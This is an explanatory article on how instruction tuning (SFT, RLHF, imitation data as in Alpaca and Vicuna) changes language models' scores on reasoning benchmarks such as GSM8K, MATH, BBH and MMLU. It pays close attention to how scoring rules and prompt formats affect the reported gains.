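# Base Models and Instruction-Tuned Models on Reasoning Benchmarks: What Fine-Tuning Such as Alpaca and Vicuna Changes

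## Base, instruction-tuned and chat-tuned models, and how reasoning is scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model. Most then train it further on requests paired with good answers, which produces an instruction-tuned model. A chat-tuned model is one whose further training uses conversations, so that it answers as one party in a dialogue. The tuned model has the same structure and number of parameters (the numbers that training sets) as the base model, but the parameters have different values.

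Researchers often give the base and tuned versions of a model the same reasoning tests, and the tuned version often, but not always, scores higher. Alpaca and Vicuna are the best-known tuned models. University researchers made them from Meta's LLaMA base models in spring 2023, using text from OpenAI's models. A difference between base and tuned scores is hard to interpret without knowing how the extra training changes a model and how the testers calculated the scores.

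### From continuing text to answering requests

Pretraining has a single objective, which is to predict the next token in a text. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, list the usual material as mainly web pages, along with textbooks, academic papers, code and some machine-written text. Some developers finish with a stage of selected mathematics and code, which they call mid-training. The objective has no separate reward for correctness, so a right answer becomes more probable only to the extent that such texts tend to contain right answers.

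The blogger tingerwu (2026), in *模型明明答對了，我們為什麼還不相信它會推理？*, gave the words "The answer to 2 + 3 is" to Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a base model from Alibaba with about 600 million parameters, and took the most probable token at every step. The model produced a space and then "5", which had a probability of 56%; the runner-up, "4", had less than 10%. It then produced a full stop and "What is the answer to 2 +", where the run ended. The sum is right, and the new question is expected, since the model was trained only to continue pages of text and a page with one sum often has a list of them.

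For a chat-tuned model, the software puts one marker before the same sum and another after it, where the answer should start. Every answer in the training data ended with an end-of-text marker, so the model should output "5" or "2 + 3 = 5" followed by that marker, at which the software stops generating. Both models may give "5" the same probability, but the chat-tuned model has also learned to end its answer.

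Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual way to teach this. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, spell out the version they used. They join the request and the answer into one sequence of tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$ and count the loss on the answer alone. If $A$ is the set of positions that the answer takes up, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j \in A} \log p_\theta\left(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}\right)$$

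Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Summing over every position would give the pretraining loss. Summing only over $A$ masks the request, so the request's tokens still serve as context, but the network isn't trained to produce them.

Suppose a training example has the request "What is 2 + 3?" and the answer "5" followed by the end marker, so that the loss has two terms. If the base model already gives "5" a probability of 0.56, as in the run above, and gives the end marker 0.01, the terms are about 0.6 and 4.6 (in natural logarithms). Most of the possible reduction in loss on this example therefore comes from learning to stop. The formula includes no check that the answer is correct, so if the example had "6" instead, training would push the network towards "6".

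Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes after SFT. People compare several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models this way in 2022. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and, as Chan and colleagues describe, widen the gap between the log-probability of the preferred answer and that of the rejected one. The training signal is human approval, on criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and people approve of clarity and good layout as well as correct reasoning.

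### The four tests

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues. People wrote the problems, and each takes between two and eight steps of adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person eats 96 ÷ 16 = 6. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues say a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem, and they estimate that fewer than 2% contain serious errors.

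MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. He can choose two yellow marbles or any of six pairs of different colours, so the answer is 7. The language models of 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the test problems. On a sample of 20 problems, a computer science PhD student who did not like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

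Most recent papers use MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test set. To get more training problems, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into its training set and kept the remaining 500, chosen at random, for evaluation.

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) covers reasoning outside mathematics as well. It consists of 23 tasks chosen from the more than 200 in BIG-Bench. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists the selection rules, mainly that no model had yet beaten the average human rater. A typical item is the logical expression "not ( ( not not True ) )". The inner part is True, so the whole is False. Other tasks involve dates, sorting words, or working out who is lying. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) points out some weaknesses in BBH. Eight of the tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing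 is right about half the time, and in the geometric shapes task a drawing with three line commands is always a triangle.

MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected them from practice exams and similar sources. Some take a little thought, such as how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. (The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the answer is 76.) Many depend more on recall. One describes a patient with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery, and answering it requires knowing which artery supplies the glands that control calcium. Wang and colleagues therefore use MMLU to measure factual knowledge, and GSM8K and BBH to measure reasoning. *GIM* (2026) argues that questions in GSM8K and MATH,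 as well as MMLU, are hard because they presuppose knowledge or training that few people have, so broader pretraining can raise a score without improving reasoning. That seems too strong for GSM8K, which requires facts like the number of eggs in a dozen, but it is fair for MMLU, where a higher score is weak evidence of better reasoning.

Leading models have nearly exhausted all of these. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, list the top five scores on MATH-500 as running from 98.2% to 99.2%, a spread of five questions. They call a test saturated when its top models can no longer be told apart statistically and are close to the best score that anyone has reached, and they measure this with an index

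$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and $SE$ is the standard error of their difference. MATH-500 gets 0.92 out of a possible 1. The figure owes something to a generous choice, because the formula behind $SE$ uses the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, which makes the error 3.4 percentage points. With all 500 questions it would be about 0.7 points and the index would fall steeply. But even then a gap of one point is only 1.4 standard errors, so nobody could rank those five models with confidence.

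*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, where the test's creators put expert level at about 89.8%. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were released without MMLU or MATH-500 scores. The evidence on BBH conflicts. Kazemi and colleagues reported in February 2025 that the best models exceeded 90% and were nearly perfect on many tasks, while Akhtar and colleagues count BBH among the tests that remain unsaturated. Their index depends on the spread of the top five scores on a leaderboard, and developers had largely stopped reporting BBH by 2025, so an old leaderboard could explain their result. The 90% figure is the better guide to how much room for improvement is left. GSM8K requires much simpler mathematics than MATH-500, so it probably can't separate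 models that score 98% on MATH-500.

These tests can still be useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version, particularly when both are small and score far below the ceiling. Near the ceiling, a difference of a point or two carries almost no information, and two models with the same score can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model compared pairs of correct solutions. Its judgements predicted performance on harder questions with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. The method was unreliable in mathematics, where it failed to beat the baseline in several of the periods tested.

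### How a program marks an answer

For multiple-choice questions, testers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options. In the original MMLU procedure, Hendrycks and colleagues end every prompt with "Answer:" and take whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the model's choice. The model generates no text, so a base model loses no marks if it would have continued with another question instead of answering. But it also can't write out its reasoning before answering, and the method requires a fixed list of options.

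A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may hold several almost identical versions of the same answer letter. A script that looks up only one of them can miss much of the probability that belongs to an answer. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), which studied the Chinchilla models on MMLU, had to word the end of its prompt so that the prediction would settle on one version instead of spreading over several.

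GSM8K and MATH have no answer options to compare, so the model writes out a solution and a program has to find the answer in it. In MATH, the reference solutions use a typesetting command to put the final answer inside a box. The grader of Hendrycks and colleagues compares the contents of the model's box with the reference, ignoring spaces, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accepting the factors of a polynomial in any order. Current practice is similar. The October 2026 paper *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* takes the last boxed answer, checks by symbolic algebra whether it equals the reference, and counts a missing or unreadable answer as wrong.

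That last rule is sensible if the aim is to measure usable output. It also gives the same zero to a model that cannot do the sum and to one that did it and put the answer somewhere else. The output of the Qwen base model, "5. What is the answer to 2 +", makes a convenient test case:

| Marking rule | What it finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable digit after the prompt | 5 | right |
| First number in the output | 5 | right |
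| Last number in the output | 2 | wrong |
| Last boxed answer | nothing | wrong |

Careful testers cut the output off where a new question begins, which makes the "last number" rule work here, and they show the model the format they want. Where they do neither, a few examples of boxed answers followed by a stop could raise a model's score from zero to full marks on sums it could already do. Extraction rules affect scores even for models that follow the format. *Skywork-Math* (2024) reports differences of up to 5% on MATH between evaluation programs with different rules, and less trouble with GSM8K, whose answers are whole numbers.

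An early comparison in the MMLU paper shows how easily the effect of fine-tuning can be confused with the effects of scoring and pretraining. UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering sets, got 48.9%, against 43.9% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps as well as size, which is probably true. But they scored GPT-3 by the probabilities it gave the four answer letters, after solved examples in the prompt, and UnifiedQA by how many tokens its written answer shared with each option. The two models also had different pretraining. These differences could account for the five-point gap.

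### Prompts, written steps and repeated attempts

A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples before the question, and a zero-shot prompt has none. In 2020, GPT-3 scored about 37.7% on MMLU zero-shot and 43.9% with up to five examples, without any change to its parameters. The examples show the model what kind of text it is continuing and what form the answers should take.

They also bear on an objection to testing base models at all. Chan and colleagues argue that nobody has trained a base model to be correct, so its output may not be an attempt at the right answer. Textbooks print wrong answers on purpose and then explain the mistake, and Chan and colleagues found such passages in an open pretraining collection. A base model might therefore continue "Answer:" with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, which would be a good continuation but would score zero. The researchers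 conclude that base models' errors are weak evidence about the limits of their reasoning, and that findings about base models may not apply to tuned ones. Few-shot examples weaken this objection considerably, because after five right answers in a row the most likely continuation is a sixth. They do not remove it, and for zero-shot scores of base models the objection seems to me close to decisive.

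In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, prompted either by examples that do the same or by an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, and it solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write full solutions but 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. On MATH, however, Hendrycks and colleagues found that written steps lowered accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that chain of thought helps when the task needs several steps, the model is large, and making models larger has so far brought little improvement. Its largest arithmetic gain was on GSM8K with PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

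It is not entirely clear why worked examples help. Schaeffer and colleagues took the three worked examples for each BBH task and replaced the reasoning with nonsense, leaving the final answers correct. In one step, for example, "not not True" becomes "not True" because English does not permit multiple negatives. Codex, OpenAI's model for code, did almost as well with these prompts as with valid ones, and better than with prompts that had only answers. This suggests that a good part of what the examples supply is a pattern to follow, in which some steps are followed by "So the answer is". However, they tested only one model, and the result does not show that the steps Codex itself wrote were nonsense.

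Benchmark scores should be reported with the settings used to produce them. Wang and colleagues, for instance, ran MMLU with no worked examples, GSM8K with eight and BBH with three.

Testers can also let a model try more than once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct; Cobbe and colleagues used the same idea under the name test@N. If a single sample solves a given problem with probability $p$, and the samples are independent, pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. Since $p$ is unknown, testers draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

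$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and then average over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in one attempt, while pass@k with a large k measures which problems it can solve at all. Training can raise one and lower the other. As Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their 6-billion-parameter model, the share of problems it solved in one guess kept rising, but the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes through the training data and then fell sharply, because the model had become overconfident and its guesses too similar. A large k can also inflate scores on tasks with few possible answers, since random guessing between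 two answers gives a pass@5 of 97%.

### What a higher score can mean

A tuned model may beat its base model because it reasons better, because it has learned to treat the prompt as a question to answer correctly, or because it writes the answer where the grader looks. More than one of these can be true. If the gain comes from format, it should shrink under a more lenient grader, or when testers compare the probabilities of the options. If the tuned model has mainly learned to treat the prompt as a question, giving the base model a few solved examples should close most of the gap. A gain from better reasoning should remain after both changes, and the clearest sign of it would be correct solutions to problems that the base model fails however often it tries. Every comparison, from OPT and BLOOM in 2022 to the base models of 2026, requires working out how much of the gap each explanation accounts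 for, and how much comes from differences in size and pretraining unrelated to tuning.

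## 2021–2022: OPT, BLOOM and the first instruction-tuned models

In 2021, few researchers outside large companies could compare a very large base model with a tuned version of it. OpenAI, for example, let people send prompts to GPT-3 but did not release its parameters. In 2022, two base models of about the same size appeared that were more open than GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B. Both had instruction-tuned versions by the end of that year.

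### The two base models

Meta AI announced OPT in May 2022 as a family of models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. It published the smaller ones and gave researchers the largest on request. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe a mostly English corpus of about 180 billion tokens from books, news, web pages and Reddit threads. They also used parts of the Pile, an open collection. They kept its mathematics exercises but dropped other parts, including its code, because these seemed to make training unstable or looked unsuitable for other reasons.

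OPT was meant to match GPT-3, and it roughly did on a zero-shot average of 14 language tasks. These included choosing the right ending for a story and working out what a pronoun refers to, but not GSM8K, MATH, BBH or MMLU. At the end of 2022, *OPT-IML*, by another Meta team (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), reported that OPT-175B scored 30.2% on BBH with three examples and 34.2% on MMLU with five. Both scores are low. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, and guessing on just the eight two-answer tasks in BBH would add about 17 points to a model's score. Size made little difference on BBH, where the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model scored 27.9%.

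BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,200 people started by Hugging Face and French NLP researchers. They trained it on a French public supercomputer, using 366 billion tokens in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. About 30% of the corpus was English and 11% was code. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) tested the model on part of SuperGLUE, a collection of English tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They used five prompts per task and did not adjust any to suit the model. BLOOM and OPT both scored well above chance on two tasks, but on most of the others their accuracy, averaged over the prompts, stayed near chance. The researchers attributed the success of particular prompts mainly to statistical variation.

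Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B, when given an instruction, tended to write a dialogue beginning with that instruction instead of carrying it out. But the SuperGLUE test compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so the form of the output can't explain the low scores. Either the models failed to interpret the prompts correctly or they could not do the tasks. Only T0, a much smaller model that had already been instruction-tuned, did well in the comparison.

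### FLAN and the question of size

This method of tuning was then about a year old. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, on 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and question answering. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that described the task in ordinary words. For example, a translation pair could become the request "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" with the answer "Le chien court". Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, so a dataset of labelled film reviews also supplied requests to write a review. Tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, a total of about 246 million tokens, or about one ten-thousandth of the number used in pretraining.

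To measure performance on unseen tasks, "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" sorted its datasets into 12 clusters and trained a separate model for each cluster it tested, leaving that cluster out. The model tested on natural language inference (whether one statement follows from another) was therefore fine-tuned without inference data, and also without paraphrase data because the two tasks are so similar.

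The tuned model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, but the comparison with its own base model is more useful here. On 15 datasets for which Iyer and colleagues list both, the average rose from 52.5% to 62.3% zero-shot and from 54.2% to 64.9% few-shot, so adding solved examples to the prompt did not close the gap. But the prompts differed. FLAN's ended with a list of the allowed answers, while Wei and colleagues tested the base model with the prompts from the GPT-3 paper because it could not handle instructions. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the few-shot score rose from 50.6% to 77.2%, and listing the options together may account for much of that gain. On the easier part of ARC, another science set, the two models were level once both had examples.

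Tuning improved only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks. Most of these tasks involve finishing a sentence or paragraph, which the model had already learned to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds little. Where tuning did help, the instructions mattered, since models that Wei and colleagues tuned on the same data without the instructions did much worse on new tasks.

"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" repeats its instruction-tuning experiment at five model sizes. Tuning raised average accuracy on unseen tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters and lowered it for those with 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. The paper suggests that a small model may use up its capacity on the 40 or so training tasks, while a larger one has room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

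Later results cast doubt on 8 billion parameters as a general threshold. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, found that tuning improved BLOOM on unseen tasks even at 560 million parameters, although the gain grew with size. However, their untuned models scored close to chance, so tuning had little room to lower the scores. Iyer and colleagues also saw no threshold, but they based that claim on models of 30 and 175 billion parameters, both well above 8 billion. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model is a better test, and its results were mixed. With examples in the prompt, tuning raised its MMLU score from 25.9% to 29.5% but lowered its BBH score from 27.9% to 26.5%. On this evidence, instruction tuning can help small models, but not on BBH's reasoning tasks.

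### OPT-IML, Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM

To make OPT-IML, the instruction-tuned version of OPT, Iyer and colleagues merged eight collections of tasks, including FLAN's, into a single collection of 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories. They trained OPT on 1,545 of these tasks for about 2 billion tokens, 0.6% of the number used in its pretraining.

The researchers distinguished three levels of generalisation. At the hardest level, the test tasks come from categories absent from training, such as word analogies. At the middle level, the task is new but the model has trained on others of its kind. At the easiest level, the model has trained on the task and only the examples are new. To keep the levels separate, they searched for 13-token sequences shared by training and test tasks, and checked about 14,000 suspicious pairs of tasks by hand. Adding more training tasks helped at the two harder levels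 and made no difference at the easiest.

OPT-IML improved on OPT much more when the prompt contained no solved examples. On 14 tasks from the original OPT paper, instruction tuning raised the 175-billion-parameter model's average from 61.4% to 68.2% zero-shot, but only from 69.9% to 70.3% with up to 32 solved examples in the prompt. Adding examples to the prompt could therefore have produced most of the improvement in the average without changing the model's parameters.

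On StoryCloze, the task of choosing a story's ending, the base model scored 82.9% zero-shot and the tuned model 83.3% with a prompt that OpenAI had refined for GPT-3. On average across a varied set of prompts written by many people, the base model scored 57.0% and the tuned model 95.0%. The base model could already do much of the task, and tuning mainly made it less dependent on the prompt's wording.

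On BBH and MMLU, the gains did persist when the prompt included a few examples. Iyer and colleagues compared their results with those of Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, which Google had made a little earlier by tuning T5 and PaLM on 1,836 tasks. All the scores below are from 2022, with three examples for BBH and five for MMLU.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | BBH, base | BBH, tuned | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned |
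|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 180 billion | 28.4% | 30.9% | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| OPT 175B | 180 billion | 30.2% | 35.7% | 34.2% | 47.1% |
| T5 11B | 1 trillion | 29.5% | 45.3% | 25.9% | 54.9% |
| PaLM 62B | 800 billion | 37.4% | 47.5% | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| PaLM 540B | 800 billion | 49.1% | 57.9% | 71.3% | 73.5% |

Instruction tuning improved OPT's scores far more on MMLU than on BBH, which is the better test of reasoning. These figures may also slightly overstate the benefit of tuning, because for this comparison Iyer and colleagues trained on their whole collection, including tasks they had previously held out.

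The differences between base models matter at least as much as the tuning. Untuned PaLM 62B beat the tuned OPT-175B on both tests with about a third of the parameters, and Flan-T5 also beat it with a sixteenth. T5's gains from tuning are hard to interpret because it was pretrained to fill gaps in text, which leaves it poorly suited to answering prompts before tuning. Iyer and colleagues could not say why OPT-IML lagged behind. They list the amount and mix of pretraining text, the architecture and the tuning method as possible causes, but all of these differed at once.

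### Worked reasoning in the tuning data

Most datasets in these collections have answers of a word or a sentence. A model trained on them learns to go straight to the answer, which hurts its performance on tests that depend on written steps. Chung and colleagues, who made Flan-PaLM, found that tuning PaLM only on tasks with direct answers severely lowered its scores when it had to use chain of thought. When they added nine datasets of worked reasoning, the tuned model did better than the untuned one both with and without written steps.

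OPT-IML was similarly sensitive. In one set of trials, Iyer and colleagues changed only each collection's share of the mix. With five examples in the prompt, the score on reasoning tasks was 23.4 for one mix and 13.1 for another with more FLAN- and T0-type data.

To test whether reasoning data would help, the OPT-IML researchers gathered 14 datasets whose answers give an explanation before the conclusion. They held out two for testing and tuned the 30-billion-parameter model with reasoning data as 1%, 2% or 4% of the training mix. The score on the two held-out tasks rose from 12.2 to 31.6. This tested the middle level of generalisation, since the model had trained on other reasoning datasets of the same form. A 1% share gave the best results over all categories, and the final OPT-IML models used it.

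The scores are in Rouge-L, which measures how many words an output shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If the output has $m$ words, the reference has $n$, and the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order (gaps are allowed) has $L$, then

$$\text{Rouge-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

usually multiplied by 100. One of the training items asks how most people feel about a person they love, and offers "care about" and "own house" among the options. The reference answer is "we care about people we love. The answer is care about", which has 11 words. A model that replies "care about" is right, and scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 11), or 31. A model that copies the explanation and then concludes "The answer is own house" is wrong, and scores 2 × 9 / (11 + 11), or 82.

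A model can raise its Rouge-L score by writing explanations of the expected length and ending them with "The answer is", whether or not they are correct. There is some sign that this happened. In the earlier trials, a model trained on the same mix without reasoning data scored 2.6 with no examples and 21.3 with five. These average about 12, so the starting figure of 12.2 is probably a mean of the two settings. A score as low as 2.6 would be expected if the model gave only an answer where the reference included an explanation. The rise to 31.6 is good evidence that the model had learned to write explanations, but weak evidence that its reasoning had improved. The accuracy gains from 1% reasoning data on MMLU and some cause-and-effect tasks are stronger evidence of better reasoning.

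Two other trials show that a change in answer format can be mistaken for a change in ability. In the first, Iyer and colleagues added solved examples to some of the training prompts to make the model better at using them. The model's five-example reasoning score fell from 18.3 to 3.3 because it now gave short answers even when the examples in the prompt had full explanations. Changing the separators between examples at test time reduced the problem considerably, which would not have happened if the model had lost the ability to reason. In the second trial, they made conversations 0.5% of the training mix. The zero-shot average over all categories fell from 46.0 to 44.8, mainly because the model stopped giving single words or short phrases where a task required them, and they left conversations out of OPT-IML.

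### BLOOMZ and its short answers

Sutawika and colleagues made BLOOMZ by tuning BLOOM on xP3, a collection they built by adding 30 multilingual datasets to T0's English training data. xP3 covers the same 46 languages as BLOOM's pretraining, with all the instructions in English, and includes translation and some programming tasks. They trained for 13 billion tokens, although Le Scao and colleagues say performance levelled off after 1 to 6 billion.

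In the SFT loss, Sutawika and colleagues divided each token's term by the length of the answer it belonged to:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|A_i|} \sum_{j \in A_i} \log p_\theta\left(t_{i,j} \mid t_{i,1}, \dots, t_{i,j-1}\right)$$

$A_i$ is the set of answer positions in example $i$, and $|A_i|$ is the answer's length. Dividing by $|A_i|$ was meant to keep long translations from outweighing multiple-choice questions in the loss. Suppose nine examples have one-token answers and a tenth has a 200-token answer. Without the division, the long answer would supply 200 of the 209 terms in the loss, or 96%, whereas dividing gives all ten answers equal weight. Most of the tasks in xP3 consist of single sentences, so the model was trained on many answers that end early.

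This tuning did no visible harm on tests where a program compares the probabilities of fixed options. On natural language inference across languages, where guessing gives 33%, BLOOM had scored near chance and BLOOMZ reached 53%. BLOOMZ also reached 82% at choosing the right ending for a story, where guessing gives 50%. Its tuning data included neither kind of task.

The results were worse when the model had to write. HumanEval asks for a Python function that matches a description, then runs the function to check it. Pass@1 fell from 15.5% for BLOOM to 12.1% for BLOOMZ. Pass@100 fell from 55.5% to 48.4%, so BLOOMZ solved fewer problems even with 100 attempts at each. Its solutions also had 70% fewer characters. Sutawika and colleagues blame the short texts in xP3, while Le Scao and colleagues suspect that xP3 had too little plain code completion, and they could both be right. A version of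 BLOOMZ tuned on data with no code had a pass@1 of 6.1%.

The best remedy Sutawika and colleagues found for short outputs was to make the software ignore the end-of-text token until the output reached a minimum length. This required no training and raised the score on one translation task by 9 points on BLEU, another measure of word overlap. In translation, at least, much of the apparent loss came from outputs that ended too soon. Ending too soon would also be a serious handicap on a GSM8K problem that takes eight written steps.

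### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, from March 2022, learned from people's requests and judgements instead of converted datasets. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI started from GPT-3 and used about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers for SFT, another 33,000 with rankings of the models' answers to train the reward model, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Human evaluators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on FLAN's data 78% of the time. The result against the FLAN-tuned model may be because only about 18% of customers' prompts were classification or question answering, the main tasks in such collections.

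On several public benchmarks, however, RLHF made GPT-3 worse. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, meaning a price in ability for making a model do what people want. DROP is the closest of these benchmarks to a reasoning test. Its questions are about a passage and require counting, comparing or sorting: one gives the share of a city's population in each age group and asks which group had the second most people. SQuAD 2 asks for facts from a passage, and HellaSwag for the most sensible continuation of a text. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models:

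| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| SQuAD 2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column is for models that kept practising next-token prediction on GPT-3's pretraining text during the reinforcement learning. Their training maximised

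$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model after SFT, and $z$ is a piece of pretraining text. The term with $\beta$ is the usual penalty for drift, and the term with $\gamma$ rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. With few-shot prompts this removed the loss on SQuAD 2 and HellaSwag and most of it on DROP and translation, and people liked the answers about as much as before. A stronger drift penalty was no substitute. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value and still did not recover the lost scores. OPT-IML's developers later borrowed the idea, and made 5% of their tuning mix pretraining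 text.

The zero-shot scores on DROP barely recovered, which may be partly due to how DROP is scored. Its score, like Rouge-L, depends on the words that the output and the reference share. For the question about age groups, the reference is "25 to 44". A model that replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its 12 words are in the reference, so it scores about 40 out of 100. SFT nearly halved GPT-3's zero-shot score and left its few-shot score unchanged. This fits a model that had begun to answer in full sentences but returned to short phrases when the examples used them. A real loss of reasoning should have lowered both scores. The further fall after RLHF is harder to explain by answer length, because it appeared even with four solved examples in the prompt.

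## Spring 2023: how Alpaca and Vicuna were made from LLaMA, and what they gained

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had people write and rank tens of thousands of answers. In March 2023, two university teams showed that OpenAI's models could supply the answers instead, for a few hundred dollars. Both teams applied SFT to LLaMA, which Meta had released to researchers a month earlier. Researchers call a stronger model's answers imitation data when a weaker model is trained to copy them.

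Both teams launched their models with side-by-side comparisons of answers but no scores on GSM8K, MATH, BBH or MMLU. The benchmark scores that came out over the next few months were much less favorable.

### The two recipes

To make Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 human-written instructions and answers from an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They used these as examples in prompts to text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which wrote 52,000 new instructions and answers in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 processors, or 24 processor-hours, and cost less than $100. The Vicuna Team (2023), which released its own model 17 days later, puts LLaMA 7B's pretraining at 82,000 processor-hours.

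To test Alpaca, five of its student authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. The requests included writing emails and social media posts, which require little step-by-step reasoning. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the true win rate could be from about 43% to 58%. Taori and colleagues also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

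The Vicuna Team, a group of students and professors mainly from Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and UC San Diego, collected about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. They removed low-quality conversations and split long ones into segments. They adapted Alpaca's training code to handle dialogue by raising the maximum length from 512 to 2,048 tokens and computing the loss on every chatbot answer, with the earlier exchanges as context. Training took a day on eight A100s. The team kept the cost to about $300 for the 13-billion-parameter model and $140 for the 7-billion one by renting spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time.

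Vicuna's training data has much longer answers than Alpaca's. Many of the same researchers later trained Vicuna on a larger set of 125,000 conversations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the average answer in that set as 373 tokens, against 65 in Alpaca's data. The original Vicuna data was never released, but Wang and colleagues measured a reproduction of it and found an average of 358. Alpaca's data has 4.4 million tokens and the larger Vicuna set has 370 million, while LLaMA's pretraining used at least a trillion.

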